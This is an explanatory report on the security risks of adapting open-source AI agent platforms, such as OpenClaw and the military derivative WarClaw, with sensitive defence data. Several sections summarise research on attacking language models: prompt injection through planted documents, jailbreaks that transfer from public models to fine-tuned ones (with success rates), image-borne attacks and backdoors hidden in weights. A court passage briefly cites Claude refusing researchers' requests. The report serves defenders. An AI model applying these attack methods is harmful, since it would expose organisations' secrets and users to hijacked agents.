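# Adapting open-source AI agent platforms with sensitive defence data: the security risks and how to manage them

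## What an agent platform consists of and what adaptation changes

An agent platform is software that lets a language model act by calling tools, keeping memory and carrying out tasks of several steps. An agent can answer a question as a chatbot does, but it can also search a database for the answer, write it up in Word and send it to a colleague. Much of this software is open source, and several companies publish open-weight models to run inside it. Anyone can download the weights of these models, which are the billions of numbers that determine how a model turns input into output. Since about 2024, armed forces and defence researchers have been adding their own data, some of it classified, to these public components and running the result on their own networks.

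The open agent platform OpenClaw drew much attention in early 2026. According to Goldman (2026), the developer Peter Steinberger created it and first released it as ClawdBot. Krebs on Security (2026) dates the release to November 2025 and describes an agent that runs on the user's computer and acts without waiting for a prompt. At least one defence supplier, EdgeRunner AI, has since built a military product on it.

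### One request through five components

Suppose an analyst at an intelligence agency asks the platform to summarise last month's reports on a harbour and draft a message about them to the planning staff. The request first reaches the runtime, the conventional program code that carries out the model's tool calls and enforces permissions. The runtime checks who the analyst is and then gathers material. It finds her preference for messages under a page in the platform's memory, which stores notes from earlier sessions. It also takes the few passages closest in content to her request from the retrieval store, an indexed collection of the agency's documents. Retrieval means looking up documents when a question comes in and placing them in the model's input, which leaves the model's weights unchanged.

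The runtime then joins the standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the note from memory, the passages and the request into one long text. It passes this text to the base model, which is the model the agency started from before adding its own data. The model can only produce text, so it cannot open a file or send a message itself. When the task requires either, the model outputs a tool call, a line in a fixed format that names a tool and the values to give it. The runtime then either carries out or blocks the call. Tools are functions such as a database query or an outgoing email. Skills are add-on packages of instructions or code that give the agent a new ability, such as writing messages in the agency's own format. The runtime adds each tool's result to the text, passes the whole text to the model again, and repeats this until the model outputs a finished draft.

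*Train the Trainers* (2026), a paper on mental-health support for soldiers, defines an agent as a program that constructs prompts, invokes the model, interprets its responses and triggers the next action without direct human intervention.

By the time the analyst has her draft, text from the agency's documents is in the retrieval store, the model's input, the draft itself, any log the runtime keeps and perhaps a new note in memory. Each copy needs the same protection as the original. The model's input also has no firm boundary between the analyst's instructions and the text of a document the runtime fetched, so a sentence that somebody planted in a report can work as a command, an attack known as prompt injection.

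Platforms that militaries already use have the same parts. CamoGPT, the US Army's in-house assistant, has user-defined tools and shared workspaces where users pool prompts and files with people they invite, according to Tradewind AI, a Pentagon marketplace for AI products. Military Embedded Systems' *AI assistant for warfighters is now in beta for military users* (2025) describes EdgeRunner AI's platform as combining a language model for military work, retrieval across several documents and adapters for particular occupations, such as logistics and combat medicine. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train for one purpose and attach to an unchanged base model. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Training an adapter is a form of fine-tuning, or further training a base model on a smaller, chosen set of data, that needs relatively little computing power.

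An organisation can adapt a platform by putting its data into the model's weights, the retrieval store or the memory. It can also rewrite the runtime or add tools without changing the model.

### Open code, open weights and open training data

People in this field use "open source" loosely, both for software whose code is public and for models whose weights are public. The difference is important to anyone who has to vouch for a system.

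An outsider who has a runtime's source code can read how it assembles the model's input, where it checks permissions, which outside packages it uses and how it stores passwords. Having a model's weights lets her run it offline, question it as much as she likes, measure how it behaves and alter it. But she cannot tell what the model has learned by reading the weights, because they are billions of numbers and no identifiable line among them corresponds to a given rule or fact. A backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present) can therefore sit in weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Open training data would let her search for planted or false documents. She could in principle also retrain the model from that data and compare the result with the published weights, but almost nobody could afford to.

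Modern model releases can include much more than weights, but they usually omit the training data. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* that the American startup released its first model, Beam, with weights for about 500 billion parameters, code templates for fine-tuning, and tools that measure how a customisation changes the model's capabilities and safety guardrails. Those tools are especially relevant to a defence organisation, which will want to know what its own fine-tuning damaged. Her list of released items contains no training data. The original training run took two months on several thousand high-end graphics cards, which gives an idea of the time and hardware an independent retraining would need.

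Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that "safety and security is frankly enhanced with open-source". TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* connects his remark to outsiders' ability to inspect and modify the internal architecture of the company's open Nemotron models. The argument is strong for code but weaker for weights, because an architecture describes how a model's parts are connected, and someone who knows it perfectly still has to test the model to find out what it will do with a given document.

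### Sensitivity levels, compartments and a fictional agency

The lowest tier of protected US government information is controlled unclassified information (CUI), which law or policy keeps from general release. Knox Systems' *What Is DoD Impact Level 4?* (2026) gives personnel files, acquisition data and export-controlled technical data as examples. Classified information ranks above CUI. Officials mark it Secret if its disclosure could seriously damage national security, and Top Secret if the damage could be exceptionally grave.

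The Pentagon assigns cloud services an Impact Level according to the information they may hold. Akamai, a cloud company, lists four: Level 2 for information approved for public release, Level 4 for CUI, Level 5 for CUI and national security systems, and Level 6 for classified information up to Secret. Press releases also use the term Impact Level 7. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes this as a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems, and Knox Systems also counts only four levels in the December 2025 edition of the Pentagon's cloud security guide. Oracle doesn't use the term in its own list, which names Levels 2, 4, 5 and 6 and then, separately, Top Secret and Special Access Program environments (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*). It is therefore worth asking a supplier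 that claims to be "IL7 ready" which authority approved what.

An Impact Level determines which machines may hold information, but not which people may read it. Security organisations restrict who may read it by using compartments, which are bodies of sensitive information open only to people approved for that subject, whatever their general clearance. They also apply the need-to-know rule, under which a person must need the information for their work as well as hold the clearance. Two analysts with Top Secret clearances may therefore have no right to see each other's files.

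The fictional agency holds 200,000 documents in three compartments, A, B and C, and its platform has 500 users. Of these, 300 have approval for A, 200 for B and 100 for C, and 20 have approval for all three. The other 480 are not allowed to see at least one compartment. If every user has at least one approval, 420 people can read only one compartment and 60 can read two. A platform that answered every question from all 200,000 documents would be suitable for only 20 people, or 4% of its users, even if every machine in the building had the right accreditation. For the other 480, any answer might be a spill, meaning that sensitive information reaches a system or person without approval to hold it.

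### Who adapts open components

EdgeRunner AI's WarClaw is the clearest case of a military agent platform derived from a public one. The company's April 2026 announcement, *EdgeRunner Releases “WarClaw” for Agentic Decision Dominance at the Tactical Edge*, calls it a "hardened agentic orchestration layer based on the popular OpenClaw agent framework". An orchestration layer corresponds roughly to the runtime and its tools, so WarClaw's link to OpenClaw is in the software, not the language model. The company did not specify which version of OpenClaw it started from, how much of the code it kept or what the hardening consisted of.

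Independent reporting adds little on this point. Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war*, which includes an interview with the founder, Tyler Saltsman, does not mention the link between WarClaw and OpenClaw. As part of the case for building something different, it cites academic tests in which agents running in OpenClaw disclosed sensitive information. Someone who read only that article would probably think WarClaw was an alternative to OpenClaw.

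The company says WarClaw searches databases, interprets intelligence reports, pulls information from the web, drafts briefings and works with Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft office programs. It runs on servers, workstations and laptops and needs no internet connection. Defense One lists the company's contracts and research agreements with Special Operations Command and the school that trains special forces, and its work for the Navy and the Army. These concern the company's technology in general and do not show that any unit depends on WarClaw today.

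EdgeRunner AI's models are also built on public ones. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) presents a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. The developers claim that the fine-tuned model matches GPT-5 on most of their own military tests. In April 2026 the company announced that it would install its platform in the Space Force's Level 5 environment over the following six months (*EdgeRunner Wins Contract with U.S. Space Force to Develop Domain-Specific AI Agents*).

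The Army began more modestly with its assistant, CamoGPT. Aidan Doyle, a data engineer on the project, told Comanse (2025), in *Army Intelligence*, that his team hosted published models from Meta, Google and Mistral and did not train any. By then CamoGPT had 75,000 users and could process unclassified information on the military network NIPRNet and classified information on its counterpart, SIPRNet. The Army has since returned it to research, where it is used to test agentic AI (DefenseScoop, *Army’s CamoGPT won’t be phased out*, 2026).

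Hosting has also led to training. In August 2026, EdgeRunner AI and the Army's AI centre announced EdgeRunner-Camo, an open-weight model fine-tuned on Army data, including data from CamoGPT. According to EdgeRunner AI's *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army Artificial Intelligence Integration Center Collaborate*, the developers used Level 5 environments whenever they handled CUI, and the model cut error rates by up to 37% on six benchmarks that the partners wrote themselves. The announcement does not specify who may download the model. It also describes the development pipeline as proprietary, so a model that began as public can become closed again at the next stage of development. More people may soon be making such models. In the U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, a programme official describes plans to let soldiers as well as developers fine-tune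 them.

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon, now called the War Department, formally admitted open models to classified networks. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle for deployment at Levels 6 and 7. Breaking Defense quotes Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, calling open source "a new effort here at the department". TechSpot reports that Nvidia's agreement centres on its Nemotron models and that Reflection had not yet released a model. Beam came out five months later, so the department had in effect cleared Reflection as a supplier before anyone outside could have examined its product.

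Admission also does not mean use. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were still finalising the details of their contracts. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that when Michael described classified work to reporters in September, the models he praised on Maven, Palantir's military data platform, were ChatGPT and Grok, both commercial products.

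*Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a second route, a June offer that lets US agencies train Nemotron models on their own data in air-gapped systems (systems with no connection to unsecured networks) and keep ownership of the resulting models.

The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, in *Artificial Eyes*, judges it very likely that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and Chinese defence firms have built intelligence tools on foreign models from Meta, OpenAI and BigScience, and on Chinese models from DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and others. The best-documented case dates from June 2024, when researchers from the PLA's Academy of Military Science and two civilian universities published an account of adapting Meta's Llama 13B for open-source military intelligence. A patent application from a state-owned defence institute that December went further,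 proposing to train a military model on human, signals and other intelligence data. The proposal is not evidence that anyone has done this, since researchers at the Academy had already listed the difficulty of training on state secrets as an obstacle.

Defence use of domestic models seems to be growing. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of PLA procurement documents over six months that specified tools based on DeepSeek's models, though the procurement site posts around 25,000 notices a day. South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT has supported *SALUTE* (2026), a study on testing and adapting language models for defence.

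### A private system with a public ancestor

All these organisations turn a public component into a private system that holds secrets. The private system has no outside users to find its faults, but adversaries can still study the code and weights it was built from.

| Component | What an adversary can study in advance | What adaptation adds |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The published weights, offline and without limit | Fine-tuned weights or adapters that may reproduce sensitive training text |
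| Runtime | The source code and its public fault reports | Local permission rules, passwords and links to internal systems |
| Tools and skills | Public packages and their documentation | Access to the organisation's mail, files and databases |
| Memory | The storage format and the rules for saving notes | A record of what named users are working on |
| Retrieval store | The search software and its ranking method | The documents themselves, with an index to them |

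Secrecy protects what is in the right-hand column but not what is in the middle one. An attacker can run the open-source system that an adapted system was built from for months, look for inputs that make it misbehave, and try only the best of them on the real target. Fine-tuning may make some of these attacks less effective, and the attacker will not know the local rules. But this testing takes few resources, and the defender cannot observe it. It also requires no unusual access. Meta's models were among those that the CamoGPT team hosted, and researchers at the Academy of Military Science had examined one closely enough to retrain it. Cheung and Lau cite similar fears among Chinese analysts that the open-source parts of the DeepSeek ecosystem could lead to code exposure, adversarial manipulation and data leaks.

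Huang is probably right that an agency gets a more secure start from code that thousands of strangers have examined than from writing its own. But that scrutiny covers only the code as it stood when the agency copied it. Later security fixes to the public version reach an air-gapped copy only if someone transfers them, and they may not fit if the agency has rewritten the surrounding code. No outside volunteers have checked the agency's own changes for faults.

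Suppose that a local change to the fictional agency's retrieval step lets passages from compartment C into answers for the 400 users who have no approval for C. Only the agency's own people can notice the error, and those 400 users are unlikely to, because they have never seen a C document and have no reason to recognise one.

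## Choosing between an open platform and a closed service

An organisation chooses its runtime and model separately. It can train an open-weight model inside a company's proprietary platform, as Palantir and Nvidia now offer US agencies, or connect an open-source runtime to a closed model, whose developer keeps the weights private. The table compares the most open option (an open-source runtime and open-weight model on the organisation's own machines) with the most closed (an agent service that a vendor operates).

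| | Open platform, run in-house | Closed service, run by a vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Staff can read the code and experiment on the weights | Staff see outputs and whatever documents the contract provides for |
| Control of data | Data stays on the organisation's machines | Data passes through machines that the vendor or a cloud company administers |
| Use without a network | Possible on an isolated server or a laptop | Needs a link to the data centre that hosts the model |
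| Dependence on a vendor | Nobody can take back a downloaded copy, but updates may stop | The vendor can change its terms, prices and models |
| Speed of security fixes | Staff must find, test and install each fix | The vendor can fix a fault for all customers at once |
| Outside monitoring | None, unless the organisation pays for it | The vendor can spot an attack on one customer and protect the others |
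| Capability | Behind the best closed models | Includes the strongest models |
| Staffing | Engineers, testers and security staff | Mainly people to manage accounts and the contract |

Much of the security advantage of a closed service comes from the vendor's constant access to it, which a defence agency wants to cut off. When a vendor installs a closed model on an accredited classified network, the data stays inside that network, but the vendor's security staff may no longer be able to monitor the traffic, and its fixes have to be brought in from outside, like anyone else's.

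### The argument for open models

In July 2026 Jensen Huang shared on X an open letter from 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir, that warned Washington against over-restricting open-weight models. Fortune (2026) reports that the signatories claim such models strengthen safety and cybersecurity. According to Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), Huang argues that outside researchers can inspect an open model, expose its weaknesses and build defences, whereas a world that relied on one closed model would have a single point of failure.

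Nvidia and other companies have also formed the Open Secure AI Alliance. According to Semafor, its founders want policymakers to treat open models as defensive assets, and they warn that blanket restrictions would concentrate power in a few closed providers. Their technical claim, in Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety*, is more modest than Huang's: security depends on the whole system around the model, including permissions, logs and evaluation, and open tools make those controls easier for many defenders to test.

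Both sides have a commercial interest. Huang told Axios that free AI should be great for chips, which are Nvidia's main product. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models, did not sign the letter. Both have warned about the security risks of Chinese open-weight models, according to TweakTown.

The risk of a single point of failure is a good reason for a country to use several models. It is a weaker reason for one agency to choose an open model, because the agency will probably settle on one or two models, open or closed. And if thousands of organisations adapt the same popular open model, they share its weaknesses much as the customers of one vendor would.

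Huang also rejects the idea that a downloaded Chinese model gives Beijing a back door, because a company can customise the model and run it in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what software can reach. A properly sealed sandbox does stop the model from sending data out, since a file of weights cannot open a network connection itself. But a back door can also mean hidden behaviour in the weights, such as deliberately poor answers on one subject. A sandbox does not prevent this, so the model needs separate tests for it.

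### Whether open means auditable

An accreditor can identify the lines of an open platform's source code that check permissions. Model weights contain no such lines, so to judge whether an open model will ever disclose a password, the accreditor has to run it many times and generalise from the results, as with a closed model.

Having the weights does improve her experiments. She can run millions of trials without a vendor limiting or observing them, keep the exact version she tested, and measure the model's internal states while it processes a text. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier on the internal states of a public model, Llama 2. The classifier predicted with around 75% accuracy or better whether a given attack would also succeed on a fine-tuned version it had not been trained on. Such a prediction is still a statistical forecast, which is much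 weaker evidence than a line of code. Closed services do not normally give their customers access to a model's internal states.

Few developers of open-weight models publish their training data, whereas a closed vendor could, in principle, show its training records to a cleared government team under contract. That team could then audit the closed model more thoroughly than most open ones, although nobody else could check its conclusions.

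### Dependence on a vendor and the removal of Anthropic

The Pentagon's experience in 2026 shows the risk of depending on one closed vendor. Anthropic insisted on contract terms barring the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of US citizens and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon rejected those terms, arguing that defence software must be available to it for all lawful purposes.

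On 3 March the Secretary of War barred Anthropic's products from the department's supply chain, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Vincent reports that on 10 September Emil Michael told reporters about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. The work on Maven had moved months earlier, and Michael expected the remaining work to move by the end of September. The full removal was therefore expected to take almost seven months, even though the department has far more power over its suppliers than most customers do. Michael said relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any sole supplier might fall behind its competitors.

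The Pentagon's remedy was to sign up more vendors, and it says its May agreements with eight companies prevent "vendor lock". Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained in a July letter to the Secretary of Defense that the department had disclosed almost nothing about the contracts. Without seeing them, outsiders cannot tell whether any of the eight companies is allowed to withdraw a model, or how much notice it would have to give.

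US Cyber Command wants to be able to switch AI models regardless of vendor or country of origin. In Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), the command's chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, spoke of operators who might want "an open-source made-in-China model". He was describing infrastructure still under construction, and his remark does not establish that the command uses a Chinese model.

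How easily an organisation can switch models depends on where it has put its data. Documents in a retrieval store will work with a new model after some adjustment. An adapter works only with the base model it was trained for, so an organisation that has used its data to train adapters or fine-tune weights must repeat the training and testing after every switch.

Open weights would have removed only part of the Pentagon's problem. A developer cannot switch off a copy on someone else's server, but a government can still forbid its use, as the litigation over Anthropic suggests. A California court struck down one designation of the company as a supply chain risk on 27 August, and on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld another under a different law. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had by then abandoned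 its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment. Two of the three judges found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Steptoe explains that they also cited Claude's refusal of researchers' requests at one agency and the company's objection to a possible military operation. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent.

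According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the court ruled that a developer's training methods can make its model a risk even if the developer has no access to the deployed copy. The same reasoning might apply to an open-weight model that an agency has downloaded, since its developer's training methods shaped it too, though the agency could retrain an open model that refused its requests. The ruling may not last. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing by the full court, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant one.

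Political limits on open models are also possible. Semafor reported that the White House was considering restrictions on access to Chinese ones.

### The work an organisation inherits

An organisation that runs its own platform takes over the patching and monitoring that a vendor would otherwise do, and fixes tend to reach private copies late. The fictional agency would need more than four full-time staff to keep one security desk watched around the clock (168 hours a week, at 40 hours per person), before allowing for leave. It would also need engineers to run the hardware and testers to check each new version, all with clearances.

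An organisation that downloads an open-weight model also has to build defences around it, because the weights come with none. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), cooperating AI agents searched for texts that would hijack other models. Three leading Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash, showed very little resistance despite their high scores on capability tests. The researchers also attacked four versions of Google's closed Gemini model after disabling the defences that operate outside it, which left it as exposed as a newly downloaded open-weight model is. They expect that even more capable frontier models might remain vulnerable, so choosing a closed service doesn't guarantee protection from these attacks.

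Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are released. If a vendor discovers a dangerous flaw in a closed model, it can withdraw the model from its service that day. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a warning and a corrected version, but every existing copy will continue to work. This protects an agency from having its model withdrawn overnight, but it also lets an adversary keep the flawed version and study it for as long as the agency uses anything derived from it.

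### Why an attack on a public model can work on a secret one

If the fictional agency fine-tunes a public model on its own reports and gives outsiders no access to the resulting model, an adversary may still be able to prepare an attack on it.

The private model encodes most texts in nearly the same way as the public one because the agency made it by adapting the public model. Training on an enormous amount of text gave the public model its internal representations, the patterns of numbers that encode, for example, what a passage is about and whether a request is one to refuse. Fine-tuning uses far less data and only adjusts these patterns, and a LoRA adapter likewise adds a relatively small correction to them.

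A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. It works by pushing the model's internal state away from the region associated with refusal. If fine-tuning hasn't moved that region much, the same input will probably work on the private model too. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) supports this explanation. The stronger the attack and the more similar the two models' representations, the more likely the attack was to succeed on both.

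Tan and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks prepared on public models also work on fine-tuned versions of those models. They fine-tuned each of eight public models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on five public datasets covering general instructions, programming and mathematics. They then prepared jailbreaks using the public models and tried them on fine-tuned versions that the attack had never queried. A standard attack succeeded in 9% to 40% of cases, depending on the base model. A method designed to find attacks that survive fine-tuning succeeded in 63% to 89%. On versions trained with LoRA, the range was 66% to 85%.

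Hiding the name of the base model would help only somewhat. The improved attack usually worked best when the researchers had prepared it on the target's base model, but in many cases an attack prepared on a different one still succeeded more than 60% of the time.

Images can also carry such attacks, which matters to any agency that analyses photographs. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested them on Qwen2-VL, a public model that accepts both pictures and text. Ordinary attack images rarely worked on fine-tuned versions of the model, but the study's improved images succeeded more than 86.5% of the time, even on versions with extra safety training. The study counted an attack as successful if the model's reply began with a set phrase of agreement and contained no words of refusal. This test is lenient, because a model can agree and then write nothing harmful. *Jailbreak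 Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* warns that weak methods of judging answers greatly overstate how well attacks transfer.

However, some results suggest that defences can work against these attacks. In *Snare* (2026), attacks transferred from three public models almost never succeeded against versions with LoRA adapters. The adapters were trained as a defence, so the result shows that an adapter can block transferred attacks, but not that an ordinary one will. Tan and colleagues also tested a defence in which the organisation secretly rearranges the model's internal numbers before fine-tuning, without changing its outputs. On four base models, this reduced their attack's success rate from 67–89% to 18–31%. They acknowledge that anyone who obtained the protected weights could get around the defence.

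These experiments all concern jailbreaks, but prompt injection is the greater threat to the agency. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested injections in simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. The best automated attack hijacked the small open model Qwen3-4B in 45.2% of attempts and OpenAI's closed GPT-5 in about 5%. Injections prepared on small open models did not carry over to GPT-5. That is encouraging for users of unrelated closed models, but the agency can infer little from it about its own case, because GPT-5 is not a fine-tuned version of those small models. The shared-representation argument should apply to injections too, but none of these figures measures how often an injection that works on a public model would also work on a private version trained on military reports.

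Even a low success rate would be a problem. If an adversary planted five documents and each had an independent 20% chance of working, the chance of at least one working would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Attacks that exploit the same weakness tend to fail together, so the true figure would probably be lower.

### How far open models are behind

The best closed models are still ahead of the best open ones, but the gap changes from month to month. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines many capability tests into its Intelligence Index. TweakTown reports that in July 2026 the open model Kimi K3 ranked third on it, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

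By late September, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, according to Artificial Analysis's *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* (2026). Xiaomi claimed 46.3 points for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of GLM-5.3 with 45 and Kimi K3 with 44, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). On Xiaomi's figure, MiMo-V2.6-Pro trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by about 12 points.

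The gap depends on which of these models a buyer can use. With Anthropic excluded, the Pentagon's best closed option on the index was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It scored 53 points in Artificial Analysis's *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (2026), which made the Pentagon's gap closer to 7 points. An organisation that refuses Chinese models loses all three open models named above, so its gap is probably wider. EdgeRunner AI claims to match GPT-5 on its own military tests, and if that is right, general scores may also matter less for narrow work.

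What users can do with a model also depends on what their platform lets them connect it to. The Pentagon's unclassified service, GenAI.mil, offers closed frontier models, but one official told Vincent that work he could do in 20 minutes at home with Claude took four hours on government systems. He blamed the lack of a programming interface, and said he couldn't build agents or use the service inside his inbox. Warren's letter quotes a department claim that staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents in five months, so the official and the department may mean different things by "agent". His complaint is still a reason not to choose a service by its model's score alone.

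### China's refusal of OpenClaw in state bodies

Organisations can also reject a platform altogether. Chinese regulators have banned employees of state-owned enterprises and government agencies from deploying OpenClaw, according to The Wire China. The Hacker News, citing Bloomberg, describes a restriction on office computers that reportedly extends to the families of military personnel.

Chinese authorities made a narrow decision to keep one open-source agent, OpenClaw, out of the offices where a leak would do the most damage. The national computer emergency team, CNCERT, had warned that OpenClaw combines weak default security settings with privileged access to the user's machine. It listed prompt injection, accidental deletion of files, malicious skills and known software faults as hazards. The authorities published advice on safer use for everyone else, and Beijing still wants more than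 70% of enterprises in sectors such as healthcare and manufacturing to use AI agents by 2027.

EdgeRunner AI started from the same software and built a product for soldiers. The two decisions are compatible because a company can spend months hardening one product, but a regulator cannot expect every state office to do that.

### When each choice is reasonable

An open platform is a reasonable choice when the work has to continue without a network connection, or when the data must not reach machines that a vendor administers. The organisation also needs enough cleared staff to patch, test and monitor the system at all hours. It should assume that adversaries have already practised attacks on the base model, and limit the agent's permissions so that a successful attack does little harm.

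A closed service makes more sense when the task needs the strongest available model and a vendor's accredited environment is acceptable for the data. The organisation should be able to accept the vendor's terms of use for every planned task, and know how much notice it would get before losing access to the model. It should also have a second model from another developer, already tested on the same work.

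A small organisation that needs to work offline but lacks the staff to maintain a platform itself can pay a supplier to maintain one with an open-weight model. It should make sure it is allowed to keep and run the weights if the supplier fails or the contract ends.

If nobody can maintain the software or restrict what the agent can access, it is sensible not to use it. A search tool that finds documents but cannot send, change or delete anything may be enough for the work.

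## Bringing in the agent software and its add-ons

An organisation that chooses an open platform has to copy other people's code onto its own network. The download includes the runtime, packages that the platform's developers took from public registries, the further packages those depend on, and connectors for services the organisation may never use. Skills come separately, often from authors the organisation doesn't know. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker alters one of these parts before the organisation copies it, and can then run code inside the network without having to break in. Most of the parts were written in good faith, but they still contain mistakes that attackers can read about in public.

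### OpenClaw's architecture and its 470 advisories

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes how a message travels through OpenClaw. A message from a service such as Slack or Telegram arrives at a channel adapter, which checks whether the sender is on a list of permitted people. The adapter passes it to the gateway, a central server that authenticates the other components and routes traffic between them. Another component assembles the input and sends it to the user's chosen model. If the model outputs a command, the gateway forwards it to a privileged program on the user's machine. That program checks the command against a list of approved ones and runs it, either in a container (a partly sealed environment) or directly on the machine.

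Between 31 January and 15 April 2026, researchers filed 470 security advisories against OpenClaw. An advisory is a notice that describes a flaw and usually its fix. Suwansathit and colleagues sorted the advisories by the layer where each flaw occurs.

| Layer | What it does | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Authenticates components and routes traffic | 121 | 25.7% |
| Channel input | Receives messages from 15 messaging platforms | 119 | 25.3% |
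| Command approval | Decides which commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | Turns tool calls into actions on files, browsers and programs | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container boundary | Confines the commands that run | 39 | 8.3% |
| Skill and plugin distribution | Installs add-ons | 28 | 6.0% |
| Model's input | Holds everything the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Host system, model provider, links between agents | Connects the platform to its surroundings | 6 | 1.3% |

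The gateway also had the most serious flaws, with 7 advisories rated critical and 47 rated high. Thirteen advisories for the channel layer describe the same mistake. Adapters identified permitted senders by a display name or username, which another person could adopt, instead of by the permanent account number that the messaging platform also supplied. Each adapter's developer made this mistake separately. The command-approval layer judged commands by their text, but the operating system can interpret the same text differently, so researchers kept finding harmful commands that passed the check.

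Some flaws were worse in combination. A tool call from the model could make the gateway reveal its access token, and whoever held the token could then rewrite the list of approved commands and run anything on the host. Three fixes in February closed this route, which no single check had fully covered. Suwansathit and colleagues conclude that each OpenClaw component treated its input as harmless and handled trust separately, so fixing flaws one by one leaves the cause in place. They recommend a single policy check on every request that passes between layers. Xu and Chen (2026) argue in *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* that the wider field has the same problem, because attacks cross layers while many defences protect only one.

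The counts partly reflect where people looked. OpenClaw gained more than 200,000 stars on GitHub, the code-sharing site, within weeks, while a platform with ten advisories may just have had fewer people examining its code. The low count for the model's input doesn't show that the risk there is low either, because an advisory normally records a fault that a programmer can correct, and nobody has a patch for a model's general tendency to follow planted instructions.

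### Listing dependencies and fixing their versions

The first step of intake is to list every package the platform contains, including those that other packages depend on. Software can compile most of the list from lock files, which record the exact version of each package. Staff can then use the list to find components that nobody knew were there and look each one up in a database of known flaws. The list misses code that somebody pasted in without a label and anything a package downloads during installation or use.

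A software bill of materials (SBOM) is this list in a machine-readable format. In 2021, the US Commerce Department specified that an SBOM should include, at a minimum, each component's supplier, name, version and other identifiers, its relationship to the components that include it, and the SBOM's author and creation time. With an SBOM, an agency can check within minutes whether it has a package with a newly reported security problem. An SBOM doesn't establish that a package is safe, and it needs an extension, the AI bill of materials, to cover models and data.

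US defence requirements for SBOMs are uneven. An Army policy of August 2024 directs acquisition programmes to require them in most new software contracts. The Pentagon's Software Fast Track, a 2025 effort to speed up approvals, also has suppliers submit them. For civilian purchasing, the White House budget office dropped its common software-security attestation in January 2026 and left agencies to decide whether to ask for an SBOM. These rules work through contracts, and downloading OpenClaw does not involve one, so an agency that takes it directly from the public project has to produce the SBOM itself.

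Next, staff fix the version of every package and record its hash, a short value that changes if the file changes. The installer then rejects any package that does not match. In March 2026, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM, a Python package that many AI systems use to call language models, that stole credentials. Fixing versions and checking hashes would have protected users. The maintainers reported that users of the official container image were unaffected because its build used fixed versions of its dependencies.

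Locking software to a specific version also preserves that version's flaws. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined all 48,682 skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*. They could determine package versions for only 3,128 skills, and 49.6% of those depended on a version with a publicly known flaw. In most of the affected skills, at least one flaw was already public when the author released the skill. Of the 1,350 vulnerable Python packages with an exact version number, 1,158 came from lists that five skill authors had carelessly exported from whole operating-system environments. An agency therefore needs to set a date for reviewing each locked version again.

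### Signatures, rebuilding and scanning

A digital signature lets staff check that a file came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it since. It catches tampering on a download site or in transit, but not a malicious release from someone who has stolen the publisher's credentials.

Cline, an open-source coding agent, distributes its command-line tool through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. In February 2026 an intruder used a stolen publishing token to release a modified version there. According to the maintainers, the only change was an added installation step that put OpenClaw on the user's machine. They replaced the release about eight hours later. Checking only the publisher's identity would not have caught it, because it came through Cline's real account.

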